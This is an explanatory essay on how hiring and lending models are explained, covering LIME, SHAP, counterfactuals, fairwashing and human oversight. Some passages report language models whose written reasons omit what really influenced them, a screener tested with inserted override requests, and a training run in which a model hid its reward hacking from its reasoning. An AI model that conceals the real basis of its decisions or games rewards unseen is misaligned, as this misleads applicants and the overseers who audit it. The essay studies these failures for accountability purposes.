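Lundberg and Lee (2017) wrote in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". The simplest such model is a points score, like the scorecards that lenders use. These scores are also common in medicine and criminal justice (*Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, 2016). Statisticians traditionally picked the inputs by hand, fitted a regression and rounded its coefficients to whole numbers. Rounding can discard real differences, since 0.6 and 1.4 both become 1. Newer methods, such as the one in *FasterRisk* (2022),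 search directly for small whole numbers that fit the data well.

A points score for the example might start at 50, add 10 for experience and subtract 20 for a gap. It would be right for three of the four kinds of applicant but would give Ana 40 instead of 30. No set of points can match all four scores, because experience adds 10 points for someone without a gap and nothing for someone with one.

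A decision tree, which is a sequence of yes/no questions, can match all of these scores. It first asks whether the applicant has a gap, and if she does, her score is 30. If she doesn't, it asks whether she has long experience, and scores her 60 if she does and 50 if she doesn't. A reader can see from the tree that experience doesn't count when there is a gap. Larger trees are harder to read. One that asks ten questions on every path has 1,024 endings, although each applicant can still follow her own path.

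An additive model gives each input a curve instead of a fixed number of points. For example, each of the first five years of experience might add a lot, and later years very little. The model then adds up the values from all the curves. The explainable boosting machine, which Microsoft Research developed, is a modern version. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) points out that this model's explanations of individual predictions are exact, because the contributions they list are the values the model adds up. Engineers can also add terms for pairs of inputs. A term of −10 for having both traits would bring Ana's total to the correct 30. Caruana and colleagues used a model of this kind when they found the misleading rule about asthma and pneumonia.

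*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argued that organisations should use interpretable models for such decisions, because explaining black boxes would entrench bad practice. Rudin also rejected the defence, often made by companies, that opaque models are more accurate, and recent tests mostly support her on this point. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six methods on 40 datasets by area under the curve. The explainable boosting machine, which is interpretable, averaged 0.919, and two popular opaque methods, LightGBM and XGBoost, both averaged 0.917. Its lead came from the 16 synthetic datasets, and on the real ones the three were about level. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested models on heart-disease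 screening, where the explainable boosting machine reached 0.843 and the best opaque model 0.844. The explainable boosting machine scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while that opaque model needed about 19 minutes.

These results come from data already arranged in columns, such as age and blood pressure, and don't show that an additive model would handle résumés or scans equally well. An engineer could turn a résumé into embeddings, as Eightfold does, and fit an additive model to those, but the applicant would get an exact sum of numbers she couldn't interpret.

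### LIME: a simple model fitted around one person

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* for models that nobody can read. It treats the model as a sealed box and works in four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of one person's record, each with some traits removed at random. For text, this means deleting words, and for a photograph, greying out patches.
2. Run the opaque model on every copy.
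3. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
4. Fit a short sum to the results, and present its coefficients as the explanation.

In mathematical terms, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

Here f(z) is the opaque model's score for a copy z, g(z) is the simple model's score for it, and π(z) is the copy's weight. L is the total error, weighted so that errors near the original count most. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, in practice usually a limit on how many traits the explanation can include.

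Ana's record has only four possible versions, so the engineer can use all of them instead of sampling. Suppose her actual record has a weight of 1, each copy with one trait removed has a weight of 1/2, and the copy with neither trait has a weight of 1/16. These weights follow LIME's usual formula, in which weight falls exponentially with the square of the distance. The best-fitting sum then starts at about 57.6, adds 1.4 for experience and subtracts 28.6 for the gap. If all four versions had the same weight, it would add 5 for experience and subtract 25 for the gap. The engineer has to choose the weights, and neither choice is obviously wrong.

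The first sum is accurate near Ana and less accurate further away. For someone with neither trait, it predicts 57.6, a pass, but the actual score is 50, a fail. LIME is designed to be accurate only near one case, and even there a sum may fit badly if the model's behaviour changes sharply. Ribeiro and colleagues note that an engineer can measure the fit on the altered copies and report it with the explanation. A refused applicant would need that figure to know how far to trust the explanation.

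LIME was most convincing as a tool for finding faults. In one test, a classifier trained to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity was right 94% of the time on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. An engineer who saw this would know that the accuracy figure was unreliable.

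### SHAP: dividing the score between the traits

Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players who earned it together. Here, the players are a person's traits, and the payout is the difference between her score and the score of some reference. The method adds her traits to the reference one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each trait makes to the score.

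Take an applicant with neither trait as the reference. She scores 50 and Ana scores 30, so the method has −20 points to divide.

| Order | Change from experience | Change from the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Experience first | 50 to 60: +10 | 60 to 30: −30 |
| Gap first | 30 to 30: 0 | 50 to 30: −20 |
| Average | +5 | −25 |

The general formula for the share of trait i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

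The sum runs over every set S of the other traits, |S| is the number of traits in S, and n is the total number of traits. The first bracket is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the traits in S come before i. With two traits, this proportion is always 1/2, which gives the plain averages in the table.

The shares add up correctly, but they are easy to misread as the effect of removing each factor. Experience gets +5, yet Ana would still score 30 without it. It gets credit only because one of the two orders adds it before the gap, when it still counts. The gap gets −25, so she might expect to score 55 without it, but she would score 60.

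Suppose the employer instead compares Ana with an applicant who has long experience and no gap. This reference scores 60, which leaves −30 points to divide. Ana has the same experience as the reference, so experience gets 0 and the gap gets −30. Her experience no longer counts in her favor, although neither Ana nor the model has changed. If the employer averaged over a group split evenly between people like this reference and people like the earlier one, experience would get +2.5 and the gap −27.5.

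Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the score has three desirable properties: the shares add up to the prediction, an absent trait gets nothing, and a trait's share never falls if the model changes to make that trait count for more. The proof applies only after somebody has decided what it means for a trait to be absent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by averaging the model's predictions over people who share the traits already added. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) showed that different definitions give such different results that the claim of uniqueness becomes meaningless. The calculation for Ana uses the version they proposed, with a single reference.

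Choosing that reference is hard. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference, and that using zero, the mean or the median can change which inputs appear to matter. Lenders face the same choice under Regulation B. Averaging over similar people splits credit between correlated inputs, so an input that the model never uses can get a large share, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains. For example, a hiring model that ignored age could appear to penalise it because age is correlated with years of experience. That explanation might alert an investigator to a proxy for age, but it would be a false description of the model's calculation.

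The computation SHAP requires also grows quickly with the number of inputs. A model with 50 inputs has more than a quadrillion combinations of present and absent traits, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample of them. Kernel SHAP, a common technique, fits a weighted sum as LIME does, with weights that Lundberg and Lee chose so that the result matches the formula.

### Counterfactual explanations and the "nearest" change

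A counterfactual explanation identifies a change in the input that would have changed the model's output, without describing the model's inner workings. The Court of Justice suggested this form of explanation for CK's phone contract. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank that refused a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 but would have granted it if the income had been £45,000.

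To find such a statement, a computer searches for an altered record x′ that minimises

λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

The first part penalises an altered record x′ if its score f(x′) misses the target y′. The second part is the distance between x′ and the person's real record, x. The search starts with a small λ and raises it until the score is close enough to the target.

If Ana's target is 60 and each changed trait counts as a distance of 1, removing the gap hits the target exactly, for a total of 1. Leaving her record alone misses by 30 points, for a total of 900λ. Doing nothing therefore has the lowest total while λ is below about 0.001, and removing the gap has the lowest total above that. Removing her experience never has the lowest total, because it adds a change without improving the score. The engineer also has to choose the target carefully. If it were the pass mark of 55, the formula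 would treat scores of 50 and 60 as equally close, although 50 is a refusal.

The nearest change is clear when there are only two yes/no traits, but with real data somebody has to decide, for example, whether one more year of experience is a bigger change than one more qualification. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how much that input typically varies between people, and adding up the results. This stops inputs measured on large scales from dominating, and it favours answers that change only a few inputs.

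They tested several distance measures on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades. One student had a college grade average of 2.7 and an admission test score of 18.3, and they looked for the changes that would have given him an average prediction. Plain squared distance produced a test score of 20.6 and a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that ends at 4. For the same student and model, their preferred distance produced a test score of 34.9 and left his grade average at 2.7.

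The test also uncovered discrimination. One Black student's explanation began "If your LSAT was 33.5, and you were 'white'", which shows that the prediction depended on race. But as the researchers point out, an explanation that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race played no part, because it describes only one set of changes that would produce a different result.

The method also treats inputs as independent. If Ana had worked through her gap, she would also have more experience, but the search changes one input and holds the other fixed. Wachter and colleagues defend this because counterfactuals can help people spot errors in their data, and a single entry can be wrong by itself. That defense holds if Ana never had a gap. If she did, she can't remove it, and the explanation gives her no advice she can follow. The researchers recommend offering several different counterfactuals for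 this reason, although in Ana's case there is only one.

### Five refusal notices for Ana

An applicant would normally see a sentence rather than a formula. The table turns each result into one.

| Method | What the notice might say | What Ana would not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | "You scored 30 because you have an employment gap. Experience counts only for applicants without a gap." | Why a gap should matter for this job |
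| LIME | "Your gap lowered your score by about 29 points, and your experience raised it by about 1." | That other weights would have given other figures |
| SHAP, compared with an applicant with neither trait | "Your gap cost you 25 points, and your experience earned you 5." | That her experience made no difference, and that she would have passed without the gap |
| SHAP, compared with an experienced applicant | "Your gap cost you 30 points." | That experience counts for applicants without a gap |
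| Counterfactual | "You would have scored 60 and passed if you had no employment gap." | That she would also have needed her experience to pass |

All five notices name the gap, so a form with room for only one reason would read the same whichever method the employer used. The differences matter when Ana decides what to do next. After reading that experience earned her 5 points, she might reasonably apply again with another qualification or a longer work history, even though no amount of experience would help. The two SHAP notices also leave out the comparison that produced the numbers, as a short notice probably would, so she can't tell what "cost you 25 points" means.

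Ben has an employment gap and little experience, so he also scores 30. "Employment gap" is an accurate reason for his refusal, but it is even less useful to him because without the gap he would score 50 and still fail.

### Explanations written by language models

Some employers now skip these methods and have a language model judge the résumé and write its own reasons. The prompt typically contains the job's requirements and the résumé. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) also includes a persona for the model to adopt, a list of criteria and some sample résumés. The screeners in *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) return a verdict of "shortlist" or "reject" and mark whether the applicant meets each requirement. The verdict and the reasons do not always correspond. When the auditors inserted requests to override the assessment, one verdict stayed the same while its reasons changed. In another case, a requirement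 changed to "not met" although the evidence the model listed still showed that the applicant met it.

A language model produces both its verdict and its reasons as text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates how probable every possible next token is, given all the text so far, and the software picks one. Suppose the first token is "reject". Once that is part of the text, the most likely continuation is a set of plausible reasons for rejecting someone. Later steps can draw on intermediate results from earlier ones, but nothing in the procedure forces the reasons to match what produced the verdict.

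Many systems have the model write its reasoning before its verdict, a method called chain of thought. The written steps can then affect the verdict, since the model calculates it from text that includes them. But the résumé is still in the prompt, and a name or an employment gap in it can influence the verdict without appearing in the steps.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give a further reason for the mismatch. A language model does many calculations in parallel, often reaching the same answer by several routes, while a prose explanation has to present a single sequence of steps. They cite an experiment in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. One set of internal calculations estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described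 adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had learned to write explanations from text by people, who add that way, but had learned to add by a separate process.

Many developers nevertheless treat the text as a record of the calculation. Barez and colleagues classified 1,000 papers on chain of thought and found that 217 relied on this assumption for their central claims, as did 14 of 35 papers on medical AI.

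Researchers disagree about how much a model can report about itself. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that a model has no access to the process behind its predictions. That claim is probably too strong. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models trained for the task described their own internal workings better than other models could, including more capable ones. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) replies that a model has this advantage because it already works with its own internal representations, so the result is not evidence of introspection. For an employer, this dispute matters less than the fact that models often lacked the ability before they were trained for it, so nobody should assume that an ordinary screening product has it.

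An employer might instead ask the model what would have changed its decision. The model then guesses at a counterfactual explanation without searching for one. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested such guesses on simple predictions about incomes, house prices and heart disease. They had run each model on every possible input, so they knew where its answer changed. When they asked what would make a house worth over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest value of every input in 46% of cases, which would work but explains very little. When they asked for the smallest change that would alter a prediction about income, the share of answers that worked fell from an average of 97% to 36%.

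Newer models may well be better at identifying which edits would change their verdicts. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) found in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* that larger models were much more likely to suggest edits that changed their own predictions. A deployer can test a suggested edit by running the altered résumé through the model in a fresh session and seeing whether the verdict changes.

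Language models also write explanations for decisions made by other software. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, had 20 models explain refusals under seven sets of rules, including those for US food assistance, public housing and student aid. Many of the applicants had two or more independent grounds for refusal. One family had too many assets for public housing and also owned a suitable home. Gemma-4-12B mentioned only the assets, so if the family reduced them and reapplied, it would be refused again.

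Arunkumar V measured how often changing the facts in an explanation could have reversed a refusal with several grounds. The rate was 92% to 99% for the strongest commercial models and 23% to 70% for the smallest open ones. The strong models averaged 84% when there were four or more grounds. Gemma-4-31B fell from 97% to 58% when the prompt left out the decision rules. Any language model is in the same position when it explains the output of a system it can't inspect.

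Arunkumar V concludes that the software that makes the decision should also supply the reasons. Three smaller models given every reason in the prompt averaged 95%. Herrewijnen and colleagues likewise think language models can help put LIME or SHAP results into plain words, but they want a fixed format and a check on the finished text, because the model can leave things out or invent causes. Even a small change of wording can mislead. A model given Ana's SHAP result might turn "+5 for experience" into "your experience strengthened your application", but she would have scored 30 without it.

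## Does an explanation describe what the model did?

Anyone can check the notices that Ana might receive, because her employer's model has only four possible scores. A real model can have dozens of inputs and more possible records than anyone could list. Neither the applicant nor the employer can then see whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Researchers have had to compare explanations with one another or build test cases with known answers.

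### Six methods, one output

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against the same refusal in another.

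The researchers then ran six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on models trained on four datasets. One of their measures, feature agreement, is the share of top inputs that two explanations have in common. A stricter one, rank agreement, counts only the inputs that are also in the same position. If two top-five lists share four inputs but only one of those is in the same position, feature agreement is 0.8 and rank agreement is 0.2.

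A neural network trained on the COMPAS data from Florida had only seven inputs. Even so, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of explanation methods ranked those inputs in roughly opposite orders for several defendants. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. But on photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked the regions of an image in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.90.

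In a follow-up study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being mistaken, because they measure different things. But a refusal notice usually has room for only one explanation, and there is no agreed way to choose it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that the methods agree more often. That would make notices more consistent, but two methods that share a weakness can agree and both be wrong.

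### A racist model with harmless reasons

LIME and SHAP do share one. Both learn about a model by feeding it altered copies of a record, and these copies often look nothing like real people. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a model to exploit this:

1. They started with a biased model. On the COMPAS data, it labelled every Black defendant high risk and everyone else low risk, and used no other information.
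2. They trained a second model to tell real records from altered copies.
3. They added a harmless model, which decided on the basis of an invented input unrelated to race.
4. They sent real records to the biased model and everything else to the harmless one.

Real defendants therefore got racist decisions, while LIME and SHAP mostly tested the harmless model. LIME ranked the invented input first for every defendant in the test set, and race appeared among the top three only about as often as any other input. The version built to fool SHAP pushed race out of first place for 84% of defendants. On German credit data, where the biased model used only gender, the corresponding figures for gender were 91% with LIME and 85% with SHAP.

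The trick works only if the detector in the second step is fairly accurate, and models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. On the COMPAS data, the model built to fool SHAP matched only 91% of the racist model's decisions, while the one built to fool LIME matched all of them. Other researchers have since proposed defences, such as *SHLIME* (2025). The simplest defence, however, is to check the decisions instead of the explanations, since a table of risk labels by race would have exposed this model immediately.

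### Fair-looking substitutes for unfair models

A company can also mislead people without altering its model. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) describes software that searches for a short list of rules that closely matches an unfair model's decisions but looks fairer. The company can then present those rules as its explanation.

Suppose a model accepts 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. A company explains the model with a list of rules that makes the same decisions, except that it rejects five of the accepted men and accepts five of the rejected women. The list agrees with the model about 190 of the 200 people, so the company could advertise it as 95% accurate, but those 10 differences cut the gap to 10 points.

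The researchers did something similar with real data. One model predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year, with a 13-point gap between men and women. Their best substitute matched the model's predictions for 91% of people and had a gap of about 6 points. On the Florida data, the substitute cut a racial gap from 17 points to 8, but it matched the model only 75% of the time, a rate low enough that an auditor might become suspicious.

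Explanations of single decisions were easier to fake. The test used 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected. Among people with records similar to each woman's, the model treated men and women differently. For each woman, the software found rules that also rejected her but showed no gap between men and women in that group. If she checked the rules against her own case, they would match the decision she received.

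At first the substitutes seemed to work slightly less well on people outside the group they were made for. But *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that the substitutes could also justify later unfair decisions, and even the decisions of other models. It concluded that they would be hard to detect in practice.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

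Even an honest company can mislead a reader with a correctly calculated attribution. Suppose a model scores applicants only on years of experience. An applicant with five years scores 60, and the reference group averages 50, so SHAP attributes +10 points to her experience. With a sixth year, her score might rise to 65, or it might fall to 55 if the model treats her as overqualified. The attribution is +10 in both cases, so she can't tell from it whether another year would help.

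Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- The shares add up to the difference between the person's score and the reference average ("completeness").
- If a model simply adds up a separate effect for each input, each input's share depends only on its own effect ("linearity").

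SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties. The theorem also requires that the input can vary around the person's actual value, with some of the reference group outside the range of changes she is asking about. The type of model must also be flexible enough to bend in different directions in different places, as neural networks can.

Under these conditions, for any two ways a model might respond when an input changes, such as rising and falling, there are models of both kinds with exactly the same attribution. A person who relies on the attribution alone therefore can't be sure of doing better than guessing. In the paper's terms, specificity is at most 1 minus sensitivity. If a rule for reading SHAP values correctly flags 80% of the cases in which more experience would hurt, then in the worst case it also wrongly flags at least 80% of the cases in which more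 experience would help, which is no better than flagging 80% of all cases at random.

A worst case may be rare, so the researchers also tested explanation methods on ordinary neural networks, using eight standard datasets. They checked whether each method could tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the model was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and other methods that use only inputs similar to the person's sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

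The theorem does not rule out every way of learning how a model behaves. If the model is linear, all of these methods describe it correctly. The slope of the model's output at a given point shows the effect of a tiny change there. Anyone who can run the model can also try a change of any size and see the result. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to find out whether a reasonably smooth model responds to any of 10 inputs, with over 90% reliability and no false alarms. The theorem also does not rule out counterfactual explanations, since running the altered record through the model shows whether the statement is true.

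Readers misinterpret SHAP values when they treat them as a forecast of what changing an input would do. The theorem does not show that the values are miscalculated.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a proof, checked in the programming language Lean, that no ranking of a model's inputs can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every pair of inputs in order) when the inputs are correlated. For example, age and years of experience usually rise together, so one hiring model might rely mainly on age and another, equally accurate, mainly on experience. If the employer replaces one model with the other and the ranking stays the same, it is wrong about one of them. The only alternative is to rank the two inputs as tied, which isn't possible in a notice that must name the main reason.

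### When the explainer has something to lose

Engineers debugging their own model want the most informative explanation they can get. A bank that has refused a loan may not want to give the customer such an explanation, because the customer could use it against the bank. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that post hoc explanations can't serve the law's purposes when the parties' interests conflict like this.

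The argument is that a company has many choices when it explains a decision. A complex model has no single true reason for an output that an expert could find, so someone has to decide what counts as the reason. The company that gives the explanation chooses the method, its settings and the reference group. It also chooses the model, and models that make nearly the same decisions can have different explanations. In one test, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP values could still differ for people who got the same prediction from both. Each choice can be defended as reasonable, so a company can steer the explanation without doing anything an outsider could call manipulation.

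Counterfactuals leave plenty of room too. On the German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual.

Suppose a bank refuses Clara a loan, using a model that takes in her income, her time in her job and her postcode. She would have got the loan with €6,000 more income, three more years in her job, or an address across the river. The bank tells her about the income, because mentioning the address might lead her to ask whether it is using postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives a blunter example, in which a bank that favours one demographic group tells a rejected applicant that double the income would have been enough.

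If the bank uses SHAP instead, it can compare Clara only with successful applicants from her own postcode. Postcode's contribution is then exactly zero because they all share it, whereas a comparison with all successful applicants might rank it first. If postcode still appears among the reasons, the bank can call it "regional economic factors". Clara's notice would be clear and contain no false statement, but it wouldn't tell her the reason she would most want to challenge.

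Bordt and colleagues conclude that such explanations are "pointless or even harmful" between opposed parties, which goes a little too far. If the notice had mentioned a bankruptcy that Clara never had, she could have corrected the record, whatever the bank's motives. Their argument is strongest when the customer's complaint is about the model itself, such as a complaint of discrimination, because the bank then has a reason to hide the answer and a respectable alternative explanation to offer.

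### What language models leave out

Some language models write out their reasoning, so nobody has to choose a method for explaining their answers. To test whether the written reasoning includes what influenced an answer, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours answer A. If the model switches to A, the hint very probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

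In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Both models are now old, and the figures depend heavily on the test. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the exercise and got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, which still left out the hint in about a quarter of cases. The paper suggests that the figure was higher because its hints were more explicit, its definition of an admission was broader, and the model may have changed since 2025.

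*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) is more useful for judging a refusal notice, because it separates the model's working text from its final answer. It covers 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight reasoning models:

| Where the model admitted using the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the working text | 55.4% |
| In both the working text and the answer | 32.3% |
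| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| Nowhere | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would therefore have found the hint in about a third of cases, compared with nearly nine in ten for someone who also read the working text. An applicant would normally see only the answer. An employer that uses such a model should keep the working text, because it may be the only record of what counted against an applicant.

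A model's written reasoning is useful only as long as training doesn't teach the model to leave things out of it. While developing Gemini 4 Argon, Google found that it had accidentally applied a penalty for "reward hacking" (taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly) to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

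This was one small run, and no Google product uses the resulting model. But in a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer of hiring software could easily add such a penalty deliberately. If it trained a model never to mention age when assessing a résumé, the model might still use age but stop saying so.

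### Would interpretable models solve the problem?

Rudin favors interpretable models partly because a separate explanation may not match what the model did. If an explanation matched a model in every case, it would be an equivalent model, and the company could use it instead. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a rejected applicant cannot tell whether hers is one of them. The fairwashing experiments show how much a company can conceal with an explanation that is wrong that often.

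Researchers disagree about whether interpretable models are less accurate. Krishna and colleagues express the common view that complex models such as deep neural networks often predict better. Rudin argues that many different models usually fit the same data about equally well, so a simple one is probably among them. The tests described earlier mostly support Rudin for tabular data, but her argument is much weaker for scans, recordings and free text. A regulator can avoid settling the general question by asking a bank that uses an opaque model to show how much worse the best interpretable model performed on the bank's own data.

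An interpretable model also helps only the people who can see it, and Epic kept its sepsis formula secret. A lender that summarizes a readable scorecard in one line still chooses the baseline. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to leave less room for manipulation, but say researchers still need to confirm this.

### Checking an explanation against the model

Companies that keep their opaque models can at least test the explanations. They can try out counterfactuals, report how well LIME fits, and retrain the model on scrambled data to see whether the explanations change. In one test by Bordt and colleagues, SHAP values from a 96% accurate cancer classifier were hard to tell apart from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

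Such tests can expose a bad explanation, but they can't show which of several passing explanations is right. All three statements about Clara's loan would pass. Running the tests also requires access to the model, which Clara doesn't have.

A court or regulator might get that access. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the company's explanations and test the decisions. She could then answer her own questions, and the bank would have no say in the method. To find out whether the postcode mattered, for example, she could take 1,000 past applications, change only the postcode, and count how many results changed.

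The racist model built by Slack and colleagues discriminated only on realistic records, so an examiner who tested it on randomly invented applicants might have seen only its harmless part. She should use real records, keep her changes plausible, and confirm that the model she is testing is the one that made the decisions. Reading the code would also help, since it would show the switch between the racist model and the harmless one. Courts have differed on whether to allow this. Pickett's lawyers got the source code they sought, but the patients suing UnitedHealth did not.

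Explanations are still useful to some people even when a model can be tested directly. A regulator can't investigate every refusal, and it may open an investigation only because a customer spotted something odd in a notice.

### Which laws require a true explanation?

Some of the rules described earlier require an explanation to be true, while others expressly require only that people can understand it.

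| Rule | Must the explanation be true? | Must it be clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B (US credit) | Yes. The lender must give the principal reasons it actually used | In part. The reasons must be specific, but the lender need not say why they counted |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Yes. It must describe the procedure "actually applied" | Yes. It must be concise and intelligible |
| Colorado's draft rules | Yes. The deployer must state the principal reasons accurately | Yes. It must use plain language |
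| AI Act, Article 86 | Not expressly | Yes. It must be "clear and meaningful" |

A court could well decide that a false explanation isn't "meaningful" under Article 86, but the article contains no explicit standard of accuracy for an applicant to rely on.

None of these rules specifies which method or comparison a company must use, so requiring a true explanation may not be enough to help Clara. Under Regulation B, the bank could argue that her postcode was not a principal reason, because it contributed nothing when she was compared with successful applicants from the same area. The GDPR would probably help her more. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, she must be able to understand which of her data the system used, and a notice that mentions only her income leaves out her postcode. But she would have to ask for that information, and the bank's notice gives her no reason to suspect that anything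 is missing.

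## Do explanations help decision-makers catch a system's errors?

Several of the rules described so far, including the AI Act's requirement for human oversight and Colorado's for human review, rely on a person to stop a system's mistakes. Explanations are meant to help that person, such as a doctor or judge, follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this by giving people a mix of right and wrong advice, with and without explanations. In most of the experiments below, explanations did little to help people catch the errors.

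### How better accuracy can hide missed errors

A decision-maker who receives an output can end up in one of four positions:

| | The system is right | The system is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She follows it | Correct decision | Over-reliance |
| She overrules it | Under-reliance | Caught error |

Suppose a recruiter makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with a tool that is right in 80 of them. Without explanations, she follows 60 of the 80 right outputs and 12 of the 20 wrong ones, so she catches 8 errors and decides correctly 68 times. Explanations then make her trust the tool more, and she follows 72 of the right outputs and 16 of the wrong ones. She now decides correctly 76 times but catches only 4 errors.

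If an experiment reported only her overall accuracy, this would look like a success for explanations. Some favourable studies could not have revealed the problem. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, covered only cases where the advice was correct.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 clinicians from 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia and two other causes were. They then saw predictions from a standard model in some cases and a deliberately biased one in others. About half of them also saw image-based explanations of the predictions. Without any AI, the clinicians' accuracy was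 73.0%.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

Clinicians lost 11 points with the biased model. Explanations recovered about 2 of those points, but this improvement was not statistically significant. The margin of error is wide, so explanations might have undone more than half of the harm or made it slightly worse.

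These explanations did reveal the fault, because they pointed to irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. An explanation can therefore be faithful enough to expose a bad model without stopping people from following it.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people online either to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or to answer questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that nobody could do well just by copying it. On the beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw the words that LIME identified as most influential were right 88% of the time.

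That small difference combined two larger, opposite ones. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most of the AI's mistakes there were obvious and made people more cautious. Low-quality explanations were probably not the main problem, because explanations chosen by a human expert did not significantly improve accuracy over the software's on either kind of review.

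*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a milder form of the recruiter's pattern. Written explanations raised the share of appropriate responses by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, cites some contrary evidence from a study in which explanations made clinicians better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. But the review reports the two together, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from catching errors.

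### When people can see the whole formula

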